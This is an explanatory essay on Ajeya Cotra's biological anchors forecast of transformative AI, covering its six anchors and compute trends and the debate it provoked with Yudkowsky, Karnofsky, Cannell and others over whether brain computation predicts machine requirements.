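# The biological anchors model of AI timelines: its critics, its defenders and what changed

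## How the model turns brain computation into a date

The biological anchors model, usually called Bio Anchors, forecasts when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra (2020) set it out in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a four-part draft with a spreadsheet. The model compares the computation needed to train a sufficiently capable AI system with the computation the richest buyer could afford in a given year. Cotra estimated the requirement from biology, chiefly from the human brain, and extended past trends to estimate what buyers could afford. The forecast date is the year in which the affordable amount catches up with the requirement. Her median forecast was near 2050.

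Cotra was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI, among other causes. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that the work ran from about May 2019, three months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-2, to July 2020, a month after GPT-3. She posted the draft that September on LessWrong, a discussion forum.

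The early end of the curve mattered more to Open Philanthropy than the widely quoted median. Cotra told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the most important question for its grants was whether anyone could make a good case for a "tens of percent" chance of transformative AI within ten to twenty years. Her colleague Holden Karnofsky had written in 2016 that the chance was at least 10% within twenty years, and the organisation had been acting on that estimate in the meantime. If Cotra had found no plausible story for the next thirty years, it would have talked much less about AI and looked harder at slow investments such as work with high-school students.

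Cotra told Filan about a 1990s forecasting tradition, which she associated with Ray Kurzweil and Marvin Minsky. Forecasters estimated the computing power of the brain, extrapolated the falling price of computing, and predicted human-level AI for the year when a computer as powerful as the brain would cost $1,000 or $10,000. The predicted dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they were too early because they left out the computation needed to find the program such a computer would run. In modern AI, finding it means training a model, which takes far more computation than running the finished one. In most of her report, she tries to estimate how much computation that training would take.

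### What the model counts

Cotra uses "transformative AI", or TAI, to mean software that affects the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. She made this precise as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of about every 25. She deliberately left open how the software works inside and whether it is one program or many. This breadth was useful for deciding what to worry about but made TAI awkward to model, so for the forecast she narrowed the target to a single trained model, many copies of which would together bring about the acceleration. She thought such a model could be somewhat less capable overall than a human worker, even if it was superhuman at some tasks.

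The model measures computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a floating-point operation, roughly a single addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s means FLOP per second. The numbers are so large that only their powers of ten matter much, and an "order of magnitude" means a factor of ten. For scale, DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Cotra treated this as the training run that used the most computation in 2019 and put its cost at around $1 million.

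The model's central quantity is the 2020 training requirement, which is the amount of computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods known in 2020, if researchers had perhaps two to five years to work out the design. Fixing the year separates the question of how hard the task is for 2020 methods from the question of how fast methods are improving. Cotra spent most of the report on the first question.

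### The six anchors

An anchor is a hypothesis, drawn from biology, about the size of the 2020 training requirement. Cotra used six, three of which start from the brain's computation per second.

Cotra's central estimate for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s. It rests on work by her colleague Joe Carlsmith, which reasons roughly that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing counts as one to ten FLOP. She then estimated that a transformative model would need 10^16 FLOP for each second of its own thinking, ten times the brain's figure. She raised the figure by about two orders of magnitude because human engineers generally build less efficient things than natural selection does (her example to Filan was the camera, which is bulkier than an eye and resolves less). She then lowered it by about one because a transformative model could do without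 some of what a brain does.

To get from running a model to training one, Cotra multiplied three terms:

training FLOP = (FLOP per second of thinking) × (effective horizon length) × (number of horizons of experience)

The last term grows with the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Cotra assumed that the median model has about 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in a brain, and that the data needed grows slightly less than proportionally, as the parameter count to the power of 0.8. The middle term, effective horizon length, is the amount of experience the model must process to get one useful training signal, measured in seconds of the model's thinking time. Cotra called it her biggest source of uncertainty and split the range into three neural-network anchors. The short-horizon anchor has a median of 32 seconds, the medium-horizon anchor nearly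 nine hours, and the long-horizon anchor about a year.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-like running speed and a horizon of one to 32 years but assumes far fewer parameters, about as many as there are bytes in the human genome (7.5 × 10^8). Its rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes that code for brains, a much smaller space than that of all possible brains.

For the remaining two anchors, Cotra estimated total training computation directly, without first estimating model size. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^24 FLOP in a billion seconds, or 32 years. She set the lifetime anchor about a thousand times higher because present training methods need far more experience than a child does. The evolution anchor is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors since the first neurons, which she estimated as about 10^16 seconds at 10^25 FLOP/s.

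| Anchor | Median 2020 requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these (more than any anchor) | no estimate | 10% |

These figures come from the original report because later accounts sometimes misstate them. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, miscounts the anchors as five and puts the evolution anchor at 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times the report's figure.

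Each median comes from a wide distribution. Cotra told Filan that her estimate of the requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude in all. She argued that if a few million dollars' worth of computation were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or would at least be making a great deal of money from something close. So she gave no probability to anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of values between 10^23 and 10^27, with smaller reductions for higher values. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and moved its median from 10^27 to the 10^28 in the table. The short-horizon anchor lost about 10% of its probability, and the others lost very little.

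An anchor's weight is the probability that it best describes the training run that would work with the least computation. Cotra chose the weights by judgement, working down from the anchor that requires the most computation. She thought it about 90% likely that as much computation as evolution used, or less, would suffice. AI systems had already matched some abilities that animals evolved, such as recognising objects, with a minute fraction of that computation. She called the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the cautious side, and thought it 80% likely that the computation it estimates, or less, would be enough. Subtracting the weights of the anchors that require less computation leaves 15% for the long horizon. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she could think of several ways for researchers to shorten a horizon of months or years to hours or days, and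 fewer ways to shorten it to seconds.

She acknowledged that the numbers were uncertain. She wrote that a reader could defensibly put 25% on "none of these", and that she could see how someone might give only a third to the long-horizon anchor or anything requiring less computation. She thought the division of weight among the anchors was even more debatable.

The weights, added up starting from the anchor that needs the least compute, total 35% before the medium-horizon anchor and 65% with it included. That puts the median of the whole distribution at around 10^34 to 10^35 FLOP, though this is a rough estimate because the anchors overlap.

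### From a requirement to a year

The rule that turns a requirement into a date is short. Transformative AI is affordable in year Y when

2020 requirement ÷ algorithmic gain since 2020 ≤ dollars spent × FLOP per dollar

with everything except the 2020 requirement taken at year Y. The left side falls as researchers find better methods, and the right side rises as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Multiplying the right side by the algorithmic gain, instead of dividing the left, gives effective compute: physical computation times the improvement in algorithms since a base year. The comparison comes out the same.

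That leaves three trends to forecast. Cotra assumed each would run at a roughly steady rate at first and then flatten towards a ceiling.

For hardware, Cotra started from about 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, which she called optimistic, and assumed that this would double every two and a half years up to a limit of 10^24. Rose Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* summarises the reasoning. Prices had recently been falling more slowly than over the long run, but the faster long-run trend had survived several changes of technology, and there were still easy savings to make in chips designed for AI. Cotra trusted the result to about 2040. She considered her hardware forecasts the "most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the quantitative estimates in her report, because industry specialists write detailed reports on the subject and she had read none of them. Epoch AI's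 *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, later also found a doubling about every two and a half years.

Cotra assumed that the most expensive single training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that this figure would double about every two years. She worked out the rate from what a company might be able to spend in 2040. As Hadshar explained it, the largest technology firms held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash, had market values around ten times that, and could borrow against them. The whole project might cost several times as much as the final run, so about $100 billion for the run itself looked possible by 2040. In the long run, Cotra capped spending at 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year. She used the Manhattan and Apollo programmes as precedents.

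Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She said she had researched this trend less than any other part of the model. The rate varies because an anchor with a low requirement leaves less room for improvement. If 10^28 FLOP were enough in 2020, the algorithms of that year would already be close to as good as they can get.

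The spreadsheet represents the requirement as a probability distribution and each trend as a single number for each year. For any year, it calculates how much computation the biggest spender could buy, then what share of the distribution lies at or below that amount after shifting the distribution down to account for better algorithms. That share is the probability that transformative AI (TAI) is affordable. Cotra assumed that nobody will build TAI this century if the true requirement is larger than every anchor. She called this assumption somewhat conservative, and it caps the probability at 90% before 2100, however fast the trends are.

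With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability reaches 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Hadshar reads the same curve as about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 for her own forecast. Karnofsky's post had made 2036 an important year, and *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probabilities for that year from the three versions of the spreadsheet Cotra published: 2% on conservative inputs, 18% on the best guess and 45% on aggressive ones. Cotra later reported that her own estimate for 2036 was about 15%. A funder asking whether the chance was at least 10% could take that as a yes, though the conservative version's 2% was below that threshold.

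### A worked example

A simplified case with round numbers makes the machinery easier to follow, and it will serve again later.

Suppose the training requirement in 2020 is 10^34 FLOP, near the middle of Cotra's distribution, and a dollar buys 10^17 FLOP that year. Assume that every two and a half years, the amount of FLOP a dollar buys doubles and better algorithms halve the requirement. Assume also that in every year some buyer is willing to spend $100 billion on one training run.

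In 2020 this buyer gets 10^11 × 10^17 = 10^28 FLOP, and the requirement is a million times larger. Two trends each double every two and a half years, so together they multiply effective compute by four over that period, or by about 1.74 a year. At that rate, effective compute takes just under 25 years to grow by a factor of a million, so the buyer can afford the required amount around 2045.

By 2045 the same $100 billion buys 10^31 FLOP, a thousand times more than in 2020. Better algorithms have also cut the requirement by a factor of a thousand, to 10^31 FLOP, so each trend closes half of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude.

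In the example, even large changes in the requirement or the budget move the date only a little. A requirement ten times larger or a budget ten times smaller delays the crossing by about four years. At that rate, the 22 orders of magnitude in Cotra's estimate of the requirement would span about ninety years, if the trends lasted that long. Changes in the growth rate have a larger effect because they apply to every year of the wait.

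Fixing spending at $100 billion from 2020 is a significant simplification. On Cotra's path the largest training run costs under $6 billion in 2030 and approaches $100 billion only towards 2040, so the example makes low requirements look affordable years too soon. It makes little difference for a requirement of 10^34, because spending on her path has reached about $100 billion by the time the lines cross. Other assumptions explain the remaining gap between 2045 and her median of 2052. If the requirement is the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34 and algorithmic progress takes three years to halve it, the lines cross in about 2049. The median moves later still because Cotra set aside 10% probability for "none of these" and because her trends flatten.

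### What the date is a date of

The model estimates the year in which it becomes affordable to reach transformative AI by one particular route, which is to train a single large model at the scale the anchors imply, using methods broadly like those of 2020. Epoch AI's visual guide to the report describes computation as a concrete proxy for the harder question of when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra similarly told Filan that this route was "something concrete that we can get a median for," rather than a prediction of how events would unfold.

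Cotra gave reasons the model could be wrong in either direction. TAI could come sooner if a collection of specialised models, perhaps with some hand-written programming, changed the economy before anyone could afford to train a single general one. It could come later if computation was not the main constraint, since a developer who could afford the chips might still lack the data or the environments in which a model can practise. Cotra guessed that such considerations roughly cancelled at the median, so she changed the model's median only slightly, from 2052 to 2050. She also expected them to matter less than the uncertainty within the model. Varying her assumptions within what she thought reasonable moved the median to as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

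The draft did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and Cotra asked readers not to circulate its key graphics on social media without the text. She wrote in the post announcing it, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that most of her effort had gone into the structure of the framework and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux".

When Filan asked whether people should have been very uncertain about the date before the report, Cotra said yes, and that they should still be very uncertain after it. She objected to how people usually distributed that uncertainty. She kept meeting people who thought that brain-sized computers were already cheap and human-level AI could arrive any day, and others who thought deep learning would never get there and put the date seventy years off. She thought the report, by estimating the cost of searching for the program, gave people a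 reason to put more of their probability on the decades in between.

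## Whether brain computation says anything about machines

Cotra's anchors are useful only if biology is a guide to how much computation a machine would need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that biology is worthless as a guide. He thought that even a correct figure for the brain's computation would be no more useful than a wrong one, and that wide error bars would not fix this.

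Yudkowsky wrote the post as a series of imaginary conversations, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 and ending with Open Philanthropy in 2020. He gives both much the same answer. He writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can think roughly as broadly as a person, while Cotra writes about transformative AI, but the difference doesn't affect this part of the dispute.

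### Three factors

Yudkowsky makes the date of AGI depend on three things:

- how much computing power is available, which people can measure and which has grown steadily;
- how much people know about cognition and algorithms, which also grows but is much harder to graph;
- how much computing power it takes to build AGI at a given level of knowledge, about which he thinks people know almost nothing.

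In symbols, let H(t) be the hardware available in year t, K(t) the state of knowledge in that year, and R(K) the hardware that AGI requires when people know K. AGI becomes possible in the first year when

H(t) ≥ R(K(t))

H rises over time and R falls as knowledge accumulates, so the two lines should eventually cross. Yudkowsky accepts this and is confident that AGI will come. But a forecaster needs to know the current values of both H and R to predict when, and nobody knows R. He illustrates the problem with a joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing today's minimum, which nobody does.

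Yudkowsky thinks the computation needed to build AI varies enormously with how much the builders know. He suggests that people with a textbook from the future could do it on a home computer from 1995, while people who knew almost nothing about minds might have to rerun something like evolution. Natural selection produced the brain without knowing anything, and he sees no reason why the brain's computation should mark the point between these extremes where human engineers will succeed.

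In Cotra's model, hardware and spending trends give H, the halving time for algorithms stands in for the growth of K, and the anchors give R at the 2020 level of knowledge. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, Carl Shulman defended putting most of the effort into hardware. Computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and the human labour going into AI by only a few, so he thought hardware explained more of the past progress. Vanessa Kosoy replied that constant labour does not mean constant knowledge, since the same number of researchers keeps adding to it. She is right, but her objection applies to forecasts that leave knowledge out, and Cotra's includes it. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress may be wrong, but evidence can correct it. The anchors are more open to doubt, because no trend line shows how much computation an unbuilt machine will need.

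Some of the model would survive without the anchors. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI timelines, wrote under the same post that he throws out the six anchors when he uses Cotra's framework. He enters his own probabilities for each order of magnitude of the compute requirement, and the anchors are only one influence on them. Adam Shimi, another commenter, answered that this doesn't avoid the difficulty, since nobody can estimate the requirement. Kokotajlo's procedure does at least make the uncertainty explicit. But he still has to choose where to centre his distribution, and if the brain is no guide, he needs another basis for that choice.

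### Moravec's forecast

Moravec is Yudkowsky's main historical example. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he started from the retina, whose function people understand unusually well. He worked out that a computer vision program would need about 10^9 operations per second to detect edges and motion as the retina does, then scaled that figure up to the whole brain by the number of neurons.

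In Yudkowsky's retelling, Moravec reads off a graph that supercomputers will reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010, and concludes that "strong AI" (an older term for roughly what is now called AGI) will arrive around then. He isn't worried about errors, because computing power is growing so fast that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would move the date by only about seven years.

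Moravec's hardware forecast was nearly right. Yudkowsky says the hardware arrived in 2008. Moravec himself dates it earlier, saying that several supercomputers had passed 10^13 by the early 2000s and that Virginia Tech built another in 2004, for about six million dollars, by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers. Strong AI did not follow, and Yudkowsky thinks this is because Moravec had a good estimate of H, and perhaps of the brain, but no estimate of R.

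Yudkowsky thinks it would be unfair for someone who learned about AI after 2012 to say that Moravec forgot the computation needed for training. In 1988 a programmer wrote a chess program and ran it, and nobody could know that the field would move to methods that use vastly more computation to train a system than to run it. Cotra's correction for training therefore doesn't reassure Yudkowsky, who expects later developments to reveal a different mistake in her version.

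Commenters thought that he had the history wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, quoted a passage under Yudkowsky's post in which Moravec expects supercomputers costing $10 million to reach human-level computing power before 2010, and personal computers costing $1,000 to reach it by 2030. Christiano read him as expecting the big effects somewhere between those dates. Another commenter found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, which points to 2028. Moravec's account of his own changing estimates fits their reading better:

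| When he made the estimate | Brain (operations per second) | Method | When the hardware would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | 10^12 | Switching operations in the brain | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | Retina, scaled up by volume | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

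These dates are for hardware, and Moravec sometimes gave later ones for machines that rival people. A 1995 *Wired* headline, kept in Elon University's database of old predictions, attributes a date of 2040 to him, and his article in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* gives 2050.

Moravec's forecast is a weaker example than Yudkowsky suggests. It does show that matching the brain's computing speed doesn't by itself make a computer intelligent, but Cotra had already accounted for that. And on Christiano's reading, the forecast could still have come true when Yudkowsky cited it as a failure.

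Moravec (1998) also argued, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, that cheap computers matter because AI performance improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. He pointed out that general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the machines AI researchers used stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). After 1990 their machines improved quickly, and programs began to read text, recognise speech and drive across the country.

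The economist Robin Hanson identified a weakness in this argument more than twenty years before Yudkowsky's post. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he argued that Moravec had taken his evidence from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by computing power. Those researchers had gone into fields where they thought the main limit was the amount of knowledge in a program. Hanson saw no reason for progress in those fields to follow improvements in hardware. Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" in trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of thought. He said that most intuitive ability is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as a huge store of knowledge.

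Later evidence from language models supports Moravec on this point. These models acquire their knowledge through training, so a model that lacks knowledge needs more computation and data. This is a reason to take computation seriously as a driver of progress, but it doesn't explain why the amount a brain uses should be the amount that matters.

### Twenty watts

Yudkowsky's best-known argument on that question is a parody of Moravec's reasoning, which is that a machine will need about as much computation as a brain to do the same job. The parody applies this reasoning to energy. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so AGI should need about 20 watts too, and should arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power. This conclusion is obviously wrong, but Yudkowsky says the reasoning ought to be valid for energy if it is valid for computation.

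Brains and computers use energy in completely different ways, and Yudkowsky argues that they will use computation in completely different ways too. In his view, the energy comparison only looks sillier because people know the details. Neurons burn fuel to pump ions across their membranes, while chips pass current through transistors. Nobody knows how the brain turns computation into thought, or how the first AGI will, so people can't point to similar differences. He thinks anyone who learned the details would see at once that comparing computation was futile, and that people should allow for that now. He writes that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock," meaning that two quantities aren't related just because both are mysterious.

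A little notation helps to see how far this goes. Let B be the brain's computation, M the amount a machine needs, and r the ratio between them, M/B. Then

log M = log B + log r

If we knew that r was 1,000, the brain would be an excellent guide to machines, even though the two differed a thousandfold. The brain is useless as a guide only if we have no idea what r is. Yudkowsky therefore has to claim that r could be almost anything, which is a stronger claim than that brains and machines are very different. If that were true, learning B would leave us as uncertain about M as we were before.

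He is right about energy. Engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts long before any computer could hold a conversation, so the availability of that much power was no guide to when AI would arrive. The parody doesn't show whether computation is an equally poor guide, which is an empirical question.

### When a power anchor would work

Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, approached the parody in the same spirit. He asked what the world would have to be like for an analysis based on power to interest him, and gave six conditions:

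1. People have a reasonable way to measure the power that goes into useful computation, leaving out waste.
2. AI performance improves systematically as this power increases.
3. Machines are just now coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power use.
4. Machines are just now succeeding at tasks like vision and speech recognition, which probably mattered in evolution and which nobody has managed to reduce to explicit rules.
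5. Machines seemed to reach insect-like abilities at around the time they were using insect-like amounts of power.
6. No clearly better measure has similar properties.

He thinks power fails the last condition because extra power is mainly used to do extra computation, so one might as well count the computation. He also finds it more plausible that scientists can write software that uses computation about as efficiently as the brain does than that they can build hardware that uses energy as efficiently. Even if power met all six conditions, he would use the resulting analysis as one tool among several, which is also how he views Cotra's model.

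The list in effect describes what Karnofsky believes about computation, though he doesn't discuss the conditions one by one. The second condition has the strongest support, from both Moravec's history of AI hardware and the experience of deep learning since. The third and fourth also seem right for the years around 2020. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) estimated that a single graphics processor of 2021 had enough arithmetic power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's slow pace, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed. Matching machines to brains by memory instead of arithmetic would therefore change a forecaster's answer by three orders of magnitude, which is the sort of problem Yudkowsky expects.

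The first condition is open to doubt because people disagree about what counts as an operation in a brain. In the same peer commentary as Hanson, Anders Sandberg warned that the retina, which is flat and highly optimised, may be a poor sample of the whole brain. He counted signals between columns of cells in the cortex and got 10^16 operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure from the same year. Cotra's figure of 10^15 lies between the two.

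The fifth condition is the most interesting because insects give the only comparison at a second point on the scale. Moravec rated Navlab, a self-driving van with a 100-MIPS computer, as equal to a housefly with 100,000 neurons. Yudkowsky draws the opposite conclusion from small animals, saying that if Moravec's theory were right, the supercomputers of 1988 should have done a better job of matching a spider's agility and eyesight. The two sides more or less agree on the test, but neither ran it. Moravec got the fly's rating from his own retina-based conversion, and nobody gave the van and the fly the same task. The supercomputers of 1988 were mostly used to design nuclear weapons and break codes, not to control robots, while AI programs ran on computers with 1 MIPS.

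A commenter called greghb took up the sixth under Karnofsky's post. He suggested that a lack of suitable data and training environments might hold AI back as much as a lack of computation, and that nobody knew what suitable data and environments looked like. He connected this to the 20-watt parody because in both cases the forecaster may be measuring an input that isn't the one in short supply. Karnofsky thought this objection was stronger than those Yudkowsky had concentrated on. He still expected that if computation became plentiful and data became the obstacle, researchers would turn to data and probably solve the problem within decades.

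### Was Moravec's date a bad one?

Karnofsky also defended Moravec's record. He took the forecast to be 2010 to 2020 and compared it with the main alternative in 1988, which was most people's sense that human-level AI was nowhere near and not worth thinking about. Karnofsky's own median estimate in 2021 put transformative AI around 2060. Measured against that date, he found Moravec's forecast impressive for one made decades ahead about a technology nobody had a plan for building. If AI came sooner, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, Karnofsky thought that Moravec would look better still and that people should become noticeably more confident in the reasoning behind the forecast.

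He is right that a forecast should be judged against rival forecasts. Christiano similarly argued, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post, that anyone who says a method never works should name one that would have done better. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, replied that a criticism can be sound and useful before anyone has a full replacement.

But Karnofsky's comparison doesn't show whether reasoning from the brain improved the forecast. A forecaster who knew nothing about the retina and said "a few decades" because forecasters tend to say that would have done about as well. Karnofsky himself says that "a few decades" has been a good range for predictions over the past few decades. To credit the brain, he would need to look at more than one forecaster's date and show that people who reasoned from the brain did better than people who were equally optimistic about AI for other reasons.

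### Two paths through a space

Commenting on Karnofsky's post, Shimi restated Yudkowsky's argument in a way that many readers found clearer. He described all possible designs for a mind as a space through which evolution and human research take different paths. Researchers can have an insight and build on it, which evolution can't, and the two searches may not even be heading for the same region. Shimi thought defenders of biological anchors had to show that the paths have enough in common for the computation used in one to predict the computation needed in the other. In his view, Karnofsky had assumed this even though Yudkowsky's argument denied it.

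Karnofsky replied that the comparison with evolution is a small part of Cotra's model, which uses it mainly as an upper limit. More generally, he did not think that a large difference between two things refutes the guess that the second needs no more computation than the first took. He granted that the comparisons are loose, involve a lot of guesswork, and won't persuade someone who doesn't share certain intuitions.

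Another commenter answered Shimi more directly, arguing that researchers know about the brain evolution produced and that deep learning is partly an attempt to reverse-engineer it, most openly at DeepMind. The commenter concluded that the paths of evolution and human research are correlated, and that the burden of proof is on Yudkowsky. Shimi objected that DeepMind works nothing like evolution. That's true, but it doesn't answer the argument, because someone who copies a finished design ends up near it whatever route they take.

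Artificial neural networks borrow the brain's general plan of many simple units with adjustable connections between them. They borrow much less of how a brain learns, and nobody has copied the process that shaped the brain before birth. So the imitation gives some reason to expect that running an AI system will take roughly as much computation as running a brain, but less reason to expect the same of training. Training accounts for most of the orders of magnitude in Cotra's model. For the neural-network anchors, the median training requirement is between 10^15 and 10^22 times the computation the finished system uses in one second of thinking.

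### How efficient is the brain?

Yudkowsky claimed to know only that r can be much less than one. He is sure that a skilled enough builder could make a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than the brain makes good use of. He argues that neurons are slow. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times per second, and a rule of thumb in neuroscience is that the brain completes any quick act of perception in at most 100 steps. A fast chip can do a thousand parallel jobs one after another, but a thousand slow parts can't always do the work of one fast part, so some tasks should take far fewer operations on a chip. He also argues that transistors are precise, and that precise parts can imitate noisy ones more easily than noisy parts can imitate precise ones.

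His third reason, which started a long quarrel, is that biology is inefficient at functions that evolved recently. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to refine it. He estimates that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the laws of thermodynamics allow.

The law in question is the Landauer limit, under which erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell argued that a working computer can't get near this figure because it applies to a switch that is wrong half the time or takes infinitely long, and a reliable switch needs something closer to 1 electronvolt. Sending a bit along a wire also uses energy for every nanometre, and a synapse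 does something like an analogue multiplication, which takes many charged particles. Taking all this into account, he concluded that the brain is within roughly a factor of ten of the best that its size allows.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes each step. Physics allows a computer to recover most of the energy that represents a bit, and sets no minimum energy for moving one. The paper puts the minimum energy for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's analogue estimate. Cannell replied in the comments that he had only meant conventional computers, which don't recover the energy and are the only kind that people know how to build. He agreed that he should have said so every time. Another reader, impressed by Cannell's analysis but unsure whether it was correct, had offered a $250 prize for checking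 it.

With that qualification, the two sides largely agree on the physics. The brain is far from the ultimate limits of energy efficiency but may be close to what ordinary engineering can reach. Both results matter less to a forecast of AGI than the dispute suggests, because they concern how much energy each operation uses, while Cotra's anchors count operations. A brain could waste energy on every operation without performing more operations than it needs. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post raised this objection to the case for an efficient brain, and it applies equally to Yudkowsky's argument.

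At the Landauer limit, 20 watts would be enough for about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. Dividing that by Yudkowsky's ratio of half a million gives about 10^16, which is at the high end of the usual estimates of how many operations the brain performs per second. So his ratio already has an estimate of the brain's operations built into it. It implies that each operation uses far more energy than the physical minimum, but it doesn't measure how many operations thinking requires.

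Energy does help with B, because the brain can't perform more operations than its energy supply allows. Cannell uses this limit to rule out the highest estimates. His discussion of circuits is more useful for r. People can recognise what they see in a tenth of a second to a second. That leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps, so the visual system can't be taking many unnecessary ones. Neural networks trained on natural images usually develop first-layer detectors that resemble those in the brain's first visual area. Cannell takes this as a sign that evolution and engineering arrive at similar solutions under similar constraints, and he predicts that AGI will use computation and data in brain-like ways. He is cautious about the circuits, which he thinks are much harder to measure than energy, and vision is the best-understood of them.

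### What would show a correlation

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the premise that r could be almost anything. Karnofsky is right that a difference between brains and machines doesn't establish this, but Shimi is right that the defenders still need a reason to think r is limited to a range. They have offered two reasons, imitation and convergence, and both are better supported for running a mind than for training one.

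Measurements of r could settle much of this. Researchers would take abilities that machines and animals have to about the same degree, estimate the computation each used to learn the ability and to exercise it, and check whether the ratios fall in a band. They would need to study many such abilities, in simpler animals as well as people, and use the early ratios to predict later ones, because anyone who chooses the tasks after seeing the ratios can find a band.

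Cannell offers a rough comparison of machine and human learning, though he measures experience rather than FLOP. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached champion level at Go after about 400,000 games, ten times as many as he thinks a professional plays in ten years of training. Its successor AlphaZero needed about 40,000, the same as the professional, although it considered at least ten times as many imagined positions for each move. For language, he projected that models like GPT-3 would need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to perform as well. His estimates of the ratio of machine to human experience therefore range from about 1 for Go to about 10,000 for language.

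If the ratio r for training computation also varied by four orders of magnitude, the predicted date in the worked example would vary by about 17 years, since each order of magnitude shifts it by about four years. The full range of Cotra's estimate spans about ninety years. The brain would then be a rough but informative guide. If the ratio for further abilities varied over ten or fifteen orders of magnitude with no pattern, Yudkowsky would have been right to reject the anchors.

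## The two extreme anchors: all of evolution and one human lifetime

The evolution anchor is the largest of Cotra's six and the lifetime anchor is the smallest. Their medians differ by thirteen orders of magnitude. Critics of the evolution anchor have mostly argued that it is too low to serve as an upper limit. The lifetime anchor has a defender who thinks Cotra dismissed it too quickly.

### Counting worms

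The evolution anchor is the product of three numbers:

total FLOP = (animals alive at once) × (FLOP/s per animal) × (seconds since the first neurons)

Cotra dated the first neurons to about 600 million years ago, when animals split off from other complex life. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16. For the number of animals she used nematodes, tiny roundworms that live almost everywhere. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she took 10^21. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so she credited each worm with 10^4 FLOP/s. The result is

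10^21 × 10^4 × 10^16 = 10^41 FLOP

The worms account for most of the computation because there are so many of them. A million people, a more typical population for prehistory than today's billions, would perform 10^21 FLOP every second at 10^15 FLOP/s each, a ten-thousandth of the worms' 10^25. Seven billion people would come close to the worms' total, at 7 × 10^24, but the human population reached the billions only very recently. Cotra therefore assumed that the average ancestor was as small as a nematode, and no larger animal contributes to the final figure.

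Some readers find this absurd because the computation inside a soil worm seems to have no bearing on how humans evolved. For most of those 600 million years our ancestors were fish, then land vertebrates, and no such species has ever numbered anywhere near 10^21. The figure is closer to a total for the whole animal kingdom than for the human line, so it is a poor estimate of how much computation evolution needed to produce people. This matters less if the figure is used as an upper limit, because counting irrelevant worms only makes the total larger.

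Cotra mainly used the evolution anchor as a soft upper limit. She was 90% confident in it, partly because AlphaStar had needed so little computation. If evolution ran at 10^25 FLOP per second, AlphaStar's whole training run would equal a hundredth of a second of it. By that standard AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals, yet it played StarCraft well.

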